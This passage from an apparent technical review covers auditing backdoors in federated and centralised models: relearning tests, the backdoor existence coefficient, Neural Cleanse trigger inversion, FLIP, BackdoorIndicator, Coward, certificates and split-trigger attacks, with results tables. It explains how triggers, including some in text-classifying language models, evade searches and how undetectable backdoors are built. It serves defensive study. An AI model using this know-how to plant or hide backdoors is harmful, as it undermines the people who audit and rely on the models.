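$$G(k) = [\mathrm{ASR}_D(k) - \mathrm{ASR}_D(0)] - [\mathrm{ASR}_C(k) - \mathrm{ASR}_C(0)]$$

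The runs with *k* = 0 use only ordinary images, so they show how much the ASR changes through further training alone. Such training can sometimes strengthen a backdoor. The model passes if *G*(*k*) stays within the margin for every *k* that the auditor listed in advance.

Testing several values of *k* is better than testing one, because a single value can be too small to revive a backdoor or so large that every model learns it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) does this with models that describe images in words, retraining them on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. After two pruning defences, the backdoor returned strongly with as few as 50 samples, while the ASR rose more slowly under the paper's own defence. The paper includes an undefended model for comparison but no clean one, so its results rank the defences but don't show whether the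 best one removed the backdoor.

The choice of images can also affect the result. In two sets of runs by Min and colleagues, what appears to be the same clean model reached 8.12 per cent on the noise trigger in one set and 2.77 per cent in the other. Each run used one triggered image, so the difference may come from which image was used. Repeating the test with other images takes little compute, since five passes over 1,000 images is about a thousandth of the 100 passes over 50,000 images used to train the models.

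The repair itself may also change how fast a model learns. Xu, Xu and Zhu put never-poisoned models through the same repairs as poisoned ones. Seven of the eight repairs reduced clean accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined most of the models. They measured accuracy, not relearning, but the same control would be useful in a relearning test. If repair makes a never-poisoned model learn the backdoor faster, some of the defended model's apparent relearning is a side effect of the repair.

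Damage could also make a model so slow to learn anything that it passes the test. To check for this, the auditor can retune both models on a trigger that neither has seen. If the defended model learns this trigger much more slowly than the clean one, its slow relearning of the old trigger is weak evidence that the backdoor was removed.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

The BEC compares the defended model (*D*), the undefended poisoned model (*U*) and the clean reference model (*C*) as they process the same triggered images, and it requires no retraining.

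First, Zhu and colleagues find the neurons most involved in the backdoor by measuring trigger-activated change, which is how much a neuron's output changes when the trigger is added to an image. They select these neurons layer by layer in the undefended poisoned model, then read the outputs of the neurons in the same positions in the other two models.

The second step compares these outputs using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* hold one model's outputs, with a row for each image and a column for each output value, and let *Y* hold the other's. After subtracting each column's average, the common linear version of CKA is

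$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if both models respond to the images in the same pattern and 0 if their responses have no linear relationship.

Finally, they place the defended model on a scale between the other two. Let $S_{DU}^{(l)}$ be the CKA between the defended and undefended models in layer *l*, and $S_{CU}^{(l)}$ the CKA between the clean and undefended models. Since any model has a CKA of 1 with itself, the formula for *N* layers becomes

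$$\mathrm{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{DU}^{(l)} - S_{CU}^{(l)}}{1 - S_{CU}^{(l)}}$$

The numbers below are invented to show the calculation for a network with three layers.

| Layer | $S_{DU}$ | $S_{CU}$ | Layer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 |

The BEC is the average, 0.575, so this defended model lies slightly closer to the backdoored model than to the clean one.

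The score can be very unstable in the first layer. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, so they tend to be similar in all three models, which makes the denominator small. If $S_{DU}$ in that layer were 0.85 instead of 0.95, the layer's score would be −0.5 and the BEC would drop to 0.242. Zhu and colleagues give the BEC's range as 0 to 1, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that it can fall below 0.

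Their solution was to use only the last ten convolutional layers and pass the result through an S-shaped function. The function turns a BEC of 0 into 0.12 and a BEC of 1 into 0.88, so the transformed scores aren't comparable with the originals. An auditor would do better to report the untransformed score for each layer, since a negative value is a useful sign of noise.

### Why similar activations may be harmless

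Zhu and colleagues found high BECs in repaired models whose attack success rates (ASRs) were close to zero. For most attacks, the altered triggers that revived silent backdoors worked better on models with higher BECs. This suggests the BEC measures something relevant to security.

However, each of those correlations is based on only six repair methods. The altered triggers also had an average ASR of 61.72 per cent on clean models, compared with 79.31 per cent on repaired ones, so much of their success does not come from a leftover backdoor.

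CKA can also mislead because it ignores the overall size of the responses. If a repair shrank every backdoor-related response to a hundredth of its former strength, the repaired model's CKA with the backdoored model would still be 1, although the later layers might no longer react. CKA also subtracts the averages, and this removes any response that is the same for every triggered image, which may be a large part of the response to a fixed patch.

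A repaired model's starting weights could also inflate its score. They come from the backdoored model, so each neuron usually keeps much of its old role in normal image recognition. In a separately trained clean model, the neuron in the same position may do something unrelated. The repaired model could therefore resemble the backdoored one more closely than the clean model does, even if the repair had removed every trace of the backdoor. Calculating the BEC of a model repaired with the true trigger would show how large this effect might be.

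A low BEC isn't conclusive either. Zhu and colleagues found relatively low values for I-BAU and FT-SAM. When Min and colleagues retuned models repaired by these two methods, with the same share of poisoned training images, the ASR returned to averages of 99 and 78 per cent. The studies used different networks and partly different triggers, so the comparison is rough. Models repaired with FST had a notably high BEC and also relearned the backdoor quickly, probably because resetting the last layer leaves most of the earlier neurons' behaviour intact.

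When the two tests disagree, retuning is better evidence of a practical risk, because it measures what the model does. A high BEC shows similarity, which alone does not show that anyone could use the backdoor. But it is a reason to retune with more triggers and images, and the scores for separate layers may help locate what the repair missed.

### Applying both tests to a federated model

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that had run either test on a federated model, so any claim about how the tests would perform in federated learning is an inference. The only later use of the BEC that the searches found was by Zhu, Wei and colleagues.

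A model with a low attack success rate (ASR) may still contain a dormant backdoor. In *BadFU*, models trained with median or trimmed-mean aggregation had ASRs below 10 per cent, but a hidden behaviour later surfaced with ASRs above 90 per cent.

Both tests work under secure aggregation, but the auditor needs 1,000 images. Min and colleagues drew theirs from the training set, which the auditor of a federated model can't access, so the images have to come from elsewhere. If the clients' data is non-IID, the images will match some clients better than others, and retuning will pull the model towards the better-matched clients. Using the same images for the clean reference model largely corrects for this.

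The greater difficulty is finding a backdoored model for comparison. In the centralised experiments, every repair started from a backdoored model. If a filter protected a federated model during training, a backdoored version of it may never have existed.

| Defence | Backdoored model to compare | Retuning test | Straight path | BEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair after training | The model saved just before the repair | Applies directly | Applies directly | Applies, with the ancestry problem |
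| Filter that admitted some malicious updates | An earlier version with a high ASR, if there was one | Applies directly | Only with that earlier version | Best with that earlier version |
| Filter that admitted none | Only the undefended model from a separate run | Applies directly | Unreliable | Weak evidence |

Retuning is the easiest to transfer because it doesn't need a backdoored model. If the logs show that a filter rejected every malicious update, but the defended model still relearns faster than the clean one, either the logs are wrong or the filter has changed the defended model in some other way, perhaps by rejecting honest clients and leaving the model poorly trained on some classes. To tell these apart, the auditor can train another model with the filter on and no malicious clients, which is the federated equivalent of the repaired clean model used by Xu, Xu and Zhu.

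The straight path needs more care. Min and colleagues found that clean accuracy hardly changed along the line between a backdoored model and its repaired version. It may drop between two models from separate training runs, even if they started from the same weights. A mixture of the two might classify almost nothing correctly, and its low ASR would not show whether the backdoor remains. The auditor should measure clean accuracy along the line first and ignore the ASR wherever accuracy collapses.

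Matched training runs help with the BEC because the defended, undefended and clean models all start from the same weights, so the defended model is no more closely related to the backdoored one than the clean model is. But the models drift apart during training, and neurons in the same position may take on different roles. A low BEC could therefore result from this drift or from the absence of a backdoor. Scoring a second clean model, trained with a different seed, as if it were the defended one would indicate how far the BEC varies by chance.

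The undefended model must also contain a strong backdoor. If the attack barely worked, the clean and undefended models are nearly identical inside, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. If $S_{CU}$ is 0.98, for example, a difference of 0.01 in $S_{DU}$ changes a layer's score by 0.5.

If training will continue after deployment, the auditor can also run the retuning test through the federated system itself. One client receives the triggered images and takes part for a fixed number of rounds, with the server's defence still active. The auditor tests both the defended and the clean model this way and counts the rounds until each ASR exceeds the background rate by more than the margin. Averaging dilutes the client's updates and the filter may reject them, so a model that fails the central test could still pass this one. If the defended model crosses that threshold after five rounds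 and the clean one after 40, the leftover backdoor has made a future attack much easier.

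## Searching for triggers the auditor does not know

The retuning test and the BEC both start from a known trigger. Without one, an auditor can test only Claim 4, that no trigger in a stated class works. The usual method is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to look for a small input change that sends many inputs to one class. An audit based on it has five steps:

1. State the class: which changes to an input count as triggers, how large they may be, which source classes and targets the search covers, and what ASR counts as working.
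2. Run the search on several clean reference models, to see what it finds when nobody has planted anything.
3. Run it on poisoned models whose triggers belong to the class, and record how often it finds them.
4. Run it on the defended model with the same settings and several random starting points.
5. Test every pattern it finds on fresh inputs, using both the defended and the clean models.

A pattern that works on fresh inputs refutes Claim 4. It suggests poisoning only if the clean models have no similar weakness. If the search misses triggers that the auditor planted, finding none in the defended model is weak evidence that none exist.

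### How Neural Cleanse finds a suspicious class

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, assumes that a backdoor reduces how much an image must change for the model to assign it to the attacker's chosen class. Making a clean model classify every image as a stop sign takes a large change to the images. If a 16-pixel patch triggers a backdoor with that effect, changing about 16 pixels is enough. The method therefore looks for a class that can be produced with an unusually small change.

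For each class *y*, the auditor optimises two things over a set of clean images: the colours *u* of a pattern and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,u$$

and the search minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f(x'),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to *y*. The second is the size of the pattern, measured as the sum of all mask values, so a 4 × 4 patch that completely covers its pixels has a size of 16. The program adjusts λ as it runs, so that the pattern shrinks but still makes the model assign more than 99 per cent of the images to *y*.

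After repeating this for every class, the auditor looks for an unusually small pattern. The sizes below are invented.

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern size | 78 | 62 | 91 | 84 | 22 | 75 | 95 | 80 | 70 | 88 |
| Distance from the median | 1 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 57 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The median size is 79. The median of the distances in the last row, called the median absolute deviation, is 9. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 13.3, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Class 4 has an outlier score of 57/13.3, or 4.3, and class 1 has a score of 1.3. Wang, Yao and colleagues flag any class whose pattern is smaller than the median and whose score is above 2, so they would flag only class 4. If the pattern for class 4 had a size of 53, the class would score 1.95 and pass.

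The six backdoored models tested recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and all were trained centrally. Every backdoored model scored above 3, and every matching clean model scored below 2. In two of the face recognisers, however, the method also flagged classes that had no backdoor, including 23 in a model with 1,283 classes.

An auditor should check the threshold of 2 on clean reference models before relying on it. If pattern sizes were normally distributed and independent, about 2.3 per cent of ordinary classes would be flagged by chance, and a clean model with 43 classes would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The clean models in these tests produced fewer false alarms than that, but models trained on another dataset might not.

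The search can also be slow. It took 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 classes, or 1.3 hours when the researchers stopped early for most classes and continued only with the most suspicious ones and a random sample of the others. For larger models, they estimated that the full search would take up to 17 days.

### Training the recovered trigger away

The search may find a different pattern from the one the attacker used. In four of the six models, the pattern appeared in the same place as the original patch and looked roughly like it. In the other two, whose backdoors were built around particular neurons, the search found patterns in a different part of the image, with sizes of 311 and 574, compared with 3,481 and 3,598 for the original triggers.

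A server can use the recovered pattern to repair the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues took a tenth of the original training data (all of it for the recogniser of 65 people), added the pattern to a fifth of those images without changing their labels, and trained the model on them for one pass. The table gives the ASR of the attacker's real trigger, in per cent, with two comparisons.

| Model | Before repair | Repair with recovered pattern | Repair with real trigger | Clean images only |
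|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 |
| Traffic signs | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0.00 | 95.10 |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 |
| Faces, square built around neurons | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 10.91 |
| Faces, watermark built around neurons | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The recovered pattern worked nearly as well as the real trigger in most cases. The 6.70 per cent is probably a partial failure, because a clean model that recognises 1,283 people should rarely misidentify someone as one particular person.

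An auditor who had only the recovered pattern could badly misjudge a repair. When Wang, Yao and colleagues pruned 30 per cent of one layer's neurons in the model with the square trigger, the recovered pattern's attack success rate fell to 10.1 per cent, but the real trigger's was still 87.3 per cent. The auditor should therefore repeat the whole search after a repair instead of retesting the old pattern.

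Even a good result here supports only Claim 1. BTI-DBF works in a similar way, and the models it repaired failed the retuning test.

### Triggers and targets that the search can miss

*Neural Cleanse* assumes that one small pattern, in a fixed position, sends nearly every image to one class, and that most classes have no such pattern. The table lists backdoors that break these assumptions. The first four rows describe results from Wang, Yao and colleagues, and the last three are expectations that follow from the formula.

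| Backdoor | What happens to the search | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Large patch | On traffic signs, patches larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, no longer stood out | Inspect the patterns, and state the largest size that the search detects in control models |
| Many target classes, each with its own trigger | With more than eight of the 43 traffic signs affected, it became very hard to flag them, though the search still recovered the triggers | Compare sizes with those from clean reference models, not only with other classes |
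| Several triggers for one target | One run found one of nine patches; three rounds of search and repair brought the ASR of all nine below 5 per cent | Repeat the search after each repair |
| One source class only | The standard search can miss it; a search over pairs of classes found one on handwritten digits | Search every source-target pair |
| Every class shifted to another | No single class attracts most images | Search every source-target pair |
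| Faint pattern over the whole image | A strength of 10 per cent on a 32 × 32 image gives a size of 102, against 16 for a 4 × 4 patch | Penalise the strength of the change instead of its area |
| Natural feature, such as sunglasses | No fixed set of pixels describes it | Photograph or edit in a list of plausible features |

If a trigger raises every digit by one, it turns only the 3s into 4s, and they make up a ninth of the other digits. The search for class 4 needs a pattern that moves all of them, so the backdoor hardly helps. It would also help every class equally, so none would stand out. The auditor can instead search each source-target pair separately. With ten classes there are 90 pairs, and the ten that contain the shortcut should stand out against the other 80. However, this takes 90 searches instead of ten, and with 43 classes it takes 1,806 instead of 43.

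Racing stripes are even harder to find because their shape and position change with the car. The method's formula cannot describe them, so running the optimisation longer won't help. To make claims about natural features, an auditor has to name the features and test them.

Later evidence on other models is consistent with these limits. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US government programme in which research teams tried to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, but could perform poorly when several triggers shared a target or when the trigger looked like ordinary data. In one round on language models, a team's method had an AUC of 0.75, which means it had a 75% chance of scoring a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would have a 50% chance.

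Text triggers are harder to search for because words can't be changed gradually, as pixel values can. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares its own method with older ones for recovering triggers from language models that classify text. The older methods found the one-token trigger "mb" for only some combinations of model, data and poisoning rate, and they fell further behind the paper's method on the phrase "Tell me seriously". One older method, PICCOLO, couldn't be tested on "mb" because its list of candidate tokens didn't include that token. When auditors state which class of triggers a text audit covers, they therefore have to give the vocabulary and the maximum phrase length.

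### Searching during federated training

An auditor can run trigger inversion on a finished federated model without seeing any client's update, so secure aggregation does not prevent this. The lack of clean images may, because the server often has none. *FLIP*, by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, avoids this problem by having the honest clients search for triggers.

Each honest client receives the global model and searches for patterns that make it misclassify the client's own images. The client adds these patterns to its images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on the altered images along with its ordinary data. Averaging then carries this training into the global model, where it works against the malicious updates. The finished model also gives no prediction when its confidence is below a threshold.

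Zhang and colleagues tested patch triggers both with malicious clients that each took part in a single round and with malicious clients that took part in every round. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

| Data and attack | No defence | FLTrust | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, single round | 97.55 / 80.12 | 97.26 / 0.48 | 96.05 / 0.13 |
| Clothing, single round | 81.01 / 96.72 | 79.92 / 7.69 | 78.20 / 3.16 |
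| CIFAR-10, single round | 77.52 / 80.46 | 72.44 / 2.18 | 73.41 / 7.83 |
| Digits, every round | 98.71 / 100.00 | 91.96 / 20.60 | 96.62 / 1.93 |
| Clothing, every round | 80.35 / 99.99 | 74.63 / 35.36 | 72.99 / 17.65 |
| CIFAR-10, every round | 77.83 / 84.73 | 74.85 / 68.70 | 71.28 / 22.90 |

FLIP's advantage is clearest when the attack never stops, but its ASRs of 17.65 and 22.90 per cent mean the backdoor was not removed. Zhang and colleagues write that all the existing defences failed in this setting, but in their own results Krum had an ASR of 0.14 per cent on digits with 97.59 per cent accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Krum's ASR of 18.79 per cent was also lower than FLIP's, but its accuracy was only 40.29 per cent.

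If the confidence threshold makes the model refuse to answer a triggered image, the attack has failed, but the model may still contain the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues report that the threshold and the training are both critical to FLIP. An auditor should therefore also measure the ASR with the threshold switched off, and count refusals separately.

They also prove that the defence helps under narrow conditions. The proof covers one honest and one malicious client who train a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. It requires the recovered pattern to differ from the real trigger by no more than a calculated amount at any pixel. The auditor can check this in a simulation, but not in a deployed system, where only the attacker knows the real trigger.

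BackdoorIndicator detects malicious clients rather than triggers. It relies on the finding that a new backdoor tends to preserve an older one with the same target. Before each round, the server trains the global model to give random labels to out-of-distribution images, which are unlike anything in the task, such as handwritten characters for a model that classifies photographs. Honest training should make the model forget these labels, but training a backdoor with target "bird" should preserve the "bird" labels. After the round, the server tests each client's model on the same images. If the model's accuracy for any class exceeds a threshold, the server rejects the client and treats that class as the suspected target.

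In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) retested BackdoorIndicator on clients with very uneven labels. It caught 93 per cent of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 96 per cent on handwritten characters, more than any of the filters that only compare updates or models. But a filter that caught 93 per cent would still admit about 14 poisoned updates from an attacker who took part in 200 rounds. BackdoorIndicator also did badly against the fixed patch in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, so a high detection rate in one set-up does not guarantee a low ASR in another.

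The method also rejected many honest clients. Neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence. In Li and colleagues' experiments, honest clients' models sometimes put nearly all the test images of one label in the matching class, near or above the 95 per cent threshold. This happened even when the server had planted nothing, and random planting made it worse.

Their own method, Coward, relies on their finding that a new backdoor with a different target tends to erase an older one. The server plants a harmless backdoor of its own and rejects clients whose training has removed it. With one attacker and a fixed patch, Coward caught more than 95 per cent of malicious updates in every setting and wrongly rejected at most 10.5 per cent of honest ones. At that upper rate, a round with nine honest clients would lose about one of them.

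This collision between backdoors also matters for Claim 4. In a centralised experiment, Li and colleagues planted a second backdoor in a model and found that the first one's ASR fell much further than under ordinary fine-tuning. An auditor who tests only a known trigger might therefore credit the defence for a drop that another attacker's backdoor caused.

BackdoorIndicator and Coward produce evidence about clients during training, not about the finished model, but an auditor can use their logs to choose which target class to search first. A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no new evaluation of trigger inversion on federated models. That search was too limited to rule one out, but for now an auditor has to measure a detection rate on poisoned control models rather than take one from the literature.

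### How much a failed search is worth

Let π be the auditor's initial probability that the model contains a working backdoor, and *h* the probability that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor is

$$\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h) + 1 - \pi}$$

Suppose π is 20 per cent. If a search that detects nine in ten backdoors finds nothing, the probability falls to 2.4 per cent. If the search detects only half of backdoors, the probability falls to 11 per cent. If the trigger is a natural object and the search covers only patches, *h* is zero and the probability stays at 20 per cent.

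The auditor can estimate *h* from the control models. If the search finds the planted trigger in 18 of 20 poisoned models, the estimate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent lower bound of 72 per cent. If *h* were 72 per cent, the probability of a backdoor after a failed search would be 6.5 per cent. But the estimate holds only for triggers like those the auditor planted. A real attacker may have chosen another kind, and the auditor cannot tell from the controls how likely that is.

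A search can also fail because the optimisation stopped at a poor solution when a smaller pattern existed. More starting points reduce this risk.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some limits would remain even with unlimited controls and a perfect optimiser. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker who trains a model for someone else can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, meaning one whose running time stays practical as the problem grows.

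Their first result applies to any model and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. A valid signature triggers the backdoor, so an auditor who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge one to activate it. If forging is infeasible, the auditor cannot feasibly find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

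The second result also covers an auditor who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to models that learn from random features, a simpler family than most deep networks. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, tampering only with the random numbers. Detecting the backdoor would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, although nobody has proved this.

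These results rule out a general test for Claim 4. They don't show that a poisoned client could plant such a backdoor, because the attacker in the proofs delivers the whole model, whereas a client's update passes through averaging, other clients' training and perhaps a filter. Some ordinary poisoning is still detectable, since *Neural Cleanse* found six backdoors from standard attacks.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) proves a different kind of limit, with no cryptographic assumption. It shows that an auditor who wants to check whether two networks, *f* and *g*, give the same output for every input with values between 0 and 1 faces an NP-hard problem. A fast method that always worked would therefore also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

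The proof starts from one of these, 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of many three-part conditions. The paper shows how to turn any such formula into a small network that outputs a nonzero value for some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Comparing that network with one that always outputs zero would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution.

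NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so most real networks might be easier to compare. An auditor also only needs to know whether a short, reusable trigger controls the output, not whether two models ever disagree. Even honest models from different training runs will disagree on some inputs. The proposition therefore rules out exhaustive verification as a general solution but leaves room for searches that usually work. The cryptographic result is more worrying because it involves an attacker who can deliberately produce hard cases.

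### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove all backdoors, even undetectable ones, without learning whether there were any. The method requires the correct answers to have a known structure.

Take inputs that are strings of bits, and suppose the correct label is 1 when an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For any string *r*, the correct labels then satisfy

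$$f(x) = f(x+r) + f(r)$$

where all additions are bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. To classify *x*, the defender picks *r* at random, asks the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, and adds the two answers. Each query on its own is a completely random string, so a trigger in *x* never reaches the model intact. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of all strings, including every triggered one, the combined answer is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new random strings and taking a vote reduces the error further.

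The paper's results cover labels that are close to linear functions, polynomials and certain functions with a few dominant patterns. Nobody knows a comparable rule for photographs of cars or sentences about pasta, so the method can't yet be used for most federated models. The method does show that how a defence works can be evidence that it removed a hidden behaviour, even when no test could confirm the removal afterwards.

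In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues asked more generally when defence is possible. They describe a game in which an attacker changes a function so that it gives a different output on one trigger but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender receives a function and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker must succeed with a randomly chosen trigger, so it cannot pick one that is especially easy to hide.

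If an algorithm can efficiently learn the family of functions from examples, the defender can win efficiently. Roughly, the defender learns a replacement from the function's outputs on random inputs, where the trigger almost never occurs, and then compares the outputs of the two on the suspicious input. If a strong cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient defence exists for the family of all programs of moderate size. Large neural networks can represent such programs, so the first result doesn't cover them in general. That defence also checks an input only when it arrives, which is easier than the auditor's task of finding the trigger beforehand.

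### What a certificate adds

A certificate replaces the search for triggers with a proof that no attack below a stated size could have changed a prediction. CRFL (certifiably robust federated learning), which Xie, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, provides such a proof for backdoors. In each round, the server clips the global model's weights to limit their size, then adds random noise to them. Clipping and noise are also used on their own as a defence, but without a proof. When the model is in use, the CRFL server also makes many copies of it, adds fresh noise to each, and takes a majority vote over their predictions for every input.

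The vote makes a guarantee possible because a small shift in the weights disappears in the noise. In the simplest version, two models differ by a distance *d* in their weights, and each copy receives normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the first model's noisy copies choose the leading class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the second model's vote has the same winner whenever

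$$d < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.01, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the limit is 0.0128. For a network with 11 million weights, an attack would exceed it by moving every weight by 0.000004. More noise raises the limit but lowers accuracy.

CRFL's own formula is longer because it starts from the attack instead of the distance between two finished models. It bounds how far the malicious clients could have moved the weights, given how many there are, how much of their data they poison and how large the trigger is. The guarantee then covers every trigger up to the resulting size, including undisclosed ones. For each covered input, the vote is the same as it would have been without the poisoning.

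How much this protects in practice depends on whether real attacks stay within the bound, and at least one apparently did not. Wang, Hayase and colleagues tested CRFL among other defences over thousands of rounds, and its ASR also approached 100 per cent. If the certificate had covered those triggered images, the ASR would have stayed at the background rate. The accumulated attack must therefore have exceeded the bound, unless their version of CRFL left out part of the procedure.

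The calculation of a certificate does not depend on whether the model contains a backdoor, so a certificate is not evidence of removal. Two models with the same noise and votes get the same certificate, even if one was never attacked and the other was poisoned more heavily than the bound permits. The auditor can check that an attack planted in a simulation is within the bound, but does not know the number of malicious clients or the size of their trigger in a deployed system.

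The certificate also covers only the vote of the noisy copies, so it does not apply if someone deploys the final weights without them. An auditor who reports a certificate should give the assumed number of malicious clients, the largest trigger covered, and the share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified at that size. If that share is 60 per cent, the certificate does not guarantee a correct answer on the other 40 per cent, whatever attack success rate is measured on them.

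## A worked audit of a trigger split among several clients

In a distributed backdoor, each malicious client trains on only one piece of the trigger. Xie, Huang and colleagues introduced this attack in *DBA* (2020) and reported that it produced stronger and longer-lasting backdoors than one attacker with the whole trigger. Researchers have since used it as a standard test for defences. The experiments that Lian and colleagues ran for their critical review cover most, but not all, of the steps needed to audit such a backdoor.

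### Changing one thing at a time

The trigger is four horizontal bars, each one pixel high, in the top-left corner of the image. On CIFAR-10 the bars are six pixels wide, so the whole trigger covers 24 of an image's 1,024 pixels. The attacker wants the model to assign label 2 ("bird" in CIFAR-10) to every triggered image.

The 100 clients hold non-IID data. The runs follow the random schedule from the second section, with ten clients per round, an attack window of 200 rounds and then 100 honest rounds. Lian and colleagues compared three attacks, using the same clients, data and selection sequence for each. A single client trained on the whole trigger in the first attack, four clients did so in the second, and the same four trained on one piece each in the third. The table gives the whole trigger's ASR, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network and no defence.

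| Attack | End of the attack window | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One client, whole trigger | 51.5 | 17.2 |
| Four clients, whole trigger | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| Four clients, one piece each | 86.4 | 43.6 |

Going from one attacker to four raised the ASR by 35.5 points at the end of the window. Splitting the trigger among the four then lowered it by only 0.6 points, but after the honest rounds the gap between the split and unsplit triggers had grown to 9.6 points.

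Xie and colleagues did not test an attack like the one in the middle row. They compared one client holding the whole trigger with four clients holding a piece each. Making that comparison here would wrongly attribute 34.9 points to splitting, when they came from the extra attackers. Their conclusions about defences have the same weakness. On handwritten digits with FoolsGold, they measured an ASR of 91.55 per cent for the split trigger and 2.91 per cent for the single attacker. They took this as evidence that split triggers are stealthier, but also noted that four attackers can hold more total weight than one.

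Even the two groups of four are not perfectly matched. A client with one piece alters six pixels in each poisoned image instead of 24, so an experimenter can equalise the number of poisoned images or the number of altered pixels, but not both. When Lian and colleagues equalised the pixels by giving the whole-trigger clients a quarter as many poisoned images, the split trigger was 5.8 points ahead at the end of the attack window but 1.5 points behind after 100 honest rounds. An audit comparing the two kinds of attack should therefore state which quantity it held equal.

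### What the models learned from the pieces

A trigger's four pieces can appear in 15 combinations: four single pieces, six pairs, four groups of three and the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) of each. On CIFAR-10, with 9,000 test images outside the target class, this takes 135,000 queries per model and no further training.

The test matters because researchers have assumed that a split backdoor works only as a whole. Dao and colleagues, for example, write that it activates only when all the necessary pieces are present. Lian and colleagues count a model as needing every piece if the whole trigger has an ASR of at least 80 per cent and no smaller combination exceeds 20 per cent. The table covers 60 undefended models for each way of dividing the trigger among four clients. Its last column gives the best single piece's ASR as a share of the whole trigger's,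 only for models in which the whole trigger worked at least half the time.

| Each client trained on | Every piece needed | One piece reaches 80% | In between | Whole trigger below 80% | Best piece's share (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 0 | 19 | 24 | 17 | 86% |
| Two neighbouring pieces | 0 | 5 | 51 | 4 | 62% |
| The whole trigger | 0 | 0 | 57 | 3 | 19% |

No model needed all four pieces of the trigger for its backdoor to activate. The models trained on single pieces had learned several triggers, each of which worked partly or fully on its own. In these models, adding the other three pieces to the most effective one raised the ASR by a median of 13.2 points, compared with 76.0 points in models trained on the whole trigger.

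Whole-trigger tests are still useful. In an undefended model, the whole trigger usually works at least as well as any piece, so its ASR is a rough upper limit on the ASR of each piece. A defence can change that, so an auditor should also test the pieces on the defended model.

### ASR and admitted updates under four defences

Lian and colleagues then repeated the four-client attacks with Multi-Krum, clipping with noise, FLAME and FLTrust. They used small convolutional networks for digits and clothing, and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the whole trigger's ASR at the end of the attack window and the share of malicious updates that entered the aggregate, both in per cent. "Whole" and "pieces" refer to what the four clients trained on.

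| Data | Defence | ASR, whole | ASR, pieces | Admitted, whole | Admitted, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 92.0 | 36.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Digits | Multi-Krum | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Digits | Clipping with noise | 0.41 | 0.13 | 100 | 100 |
| Digits | FLAME | 0.12 | 0.13 | 19.6 | 23.1 |
| Digits | FLTrust | 0.16 | 0.15 | 11.9 | 10.3 |
| Clothing | None | 94.4 | 40.6 | 100 | 100 |
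| Clothing | Multi-Krum | 1.39 | 1.38 | 0.99 | 1.48 |
| Clothing | Clipping with noise | 66.2 | 2.24 | 100 | 100 |
| Clothing | FLAME | 1.65 | 0.82 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
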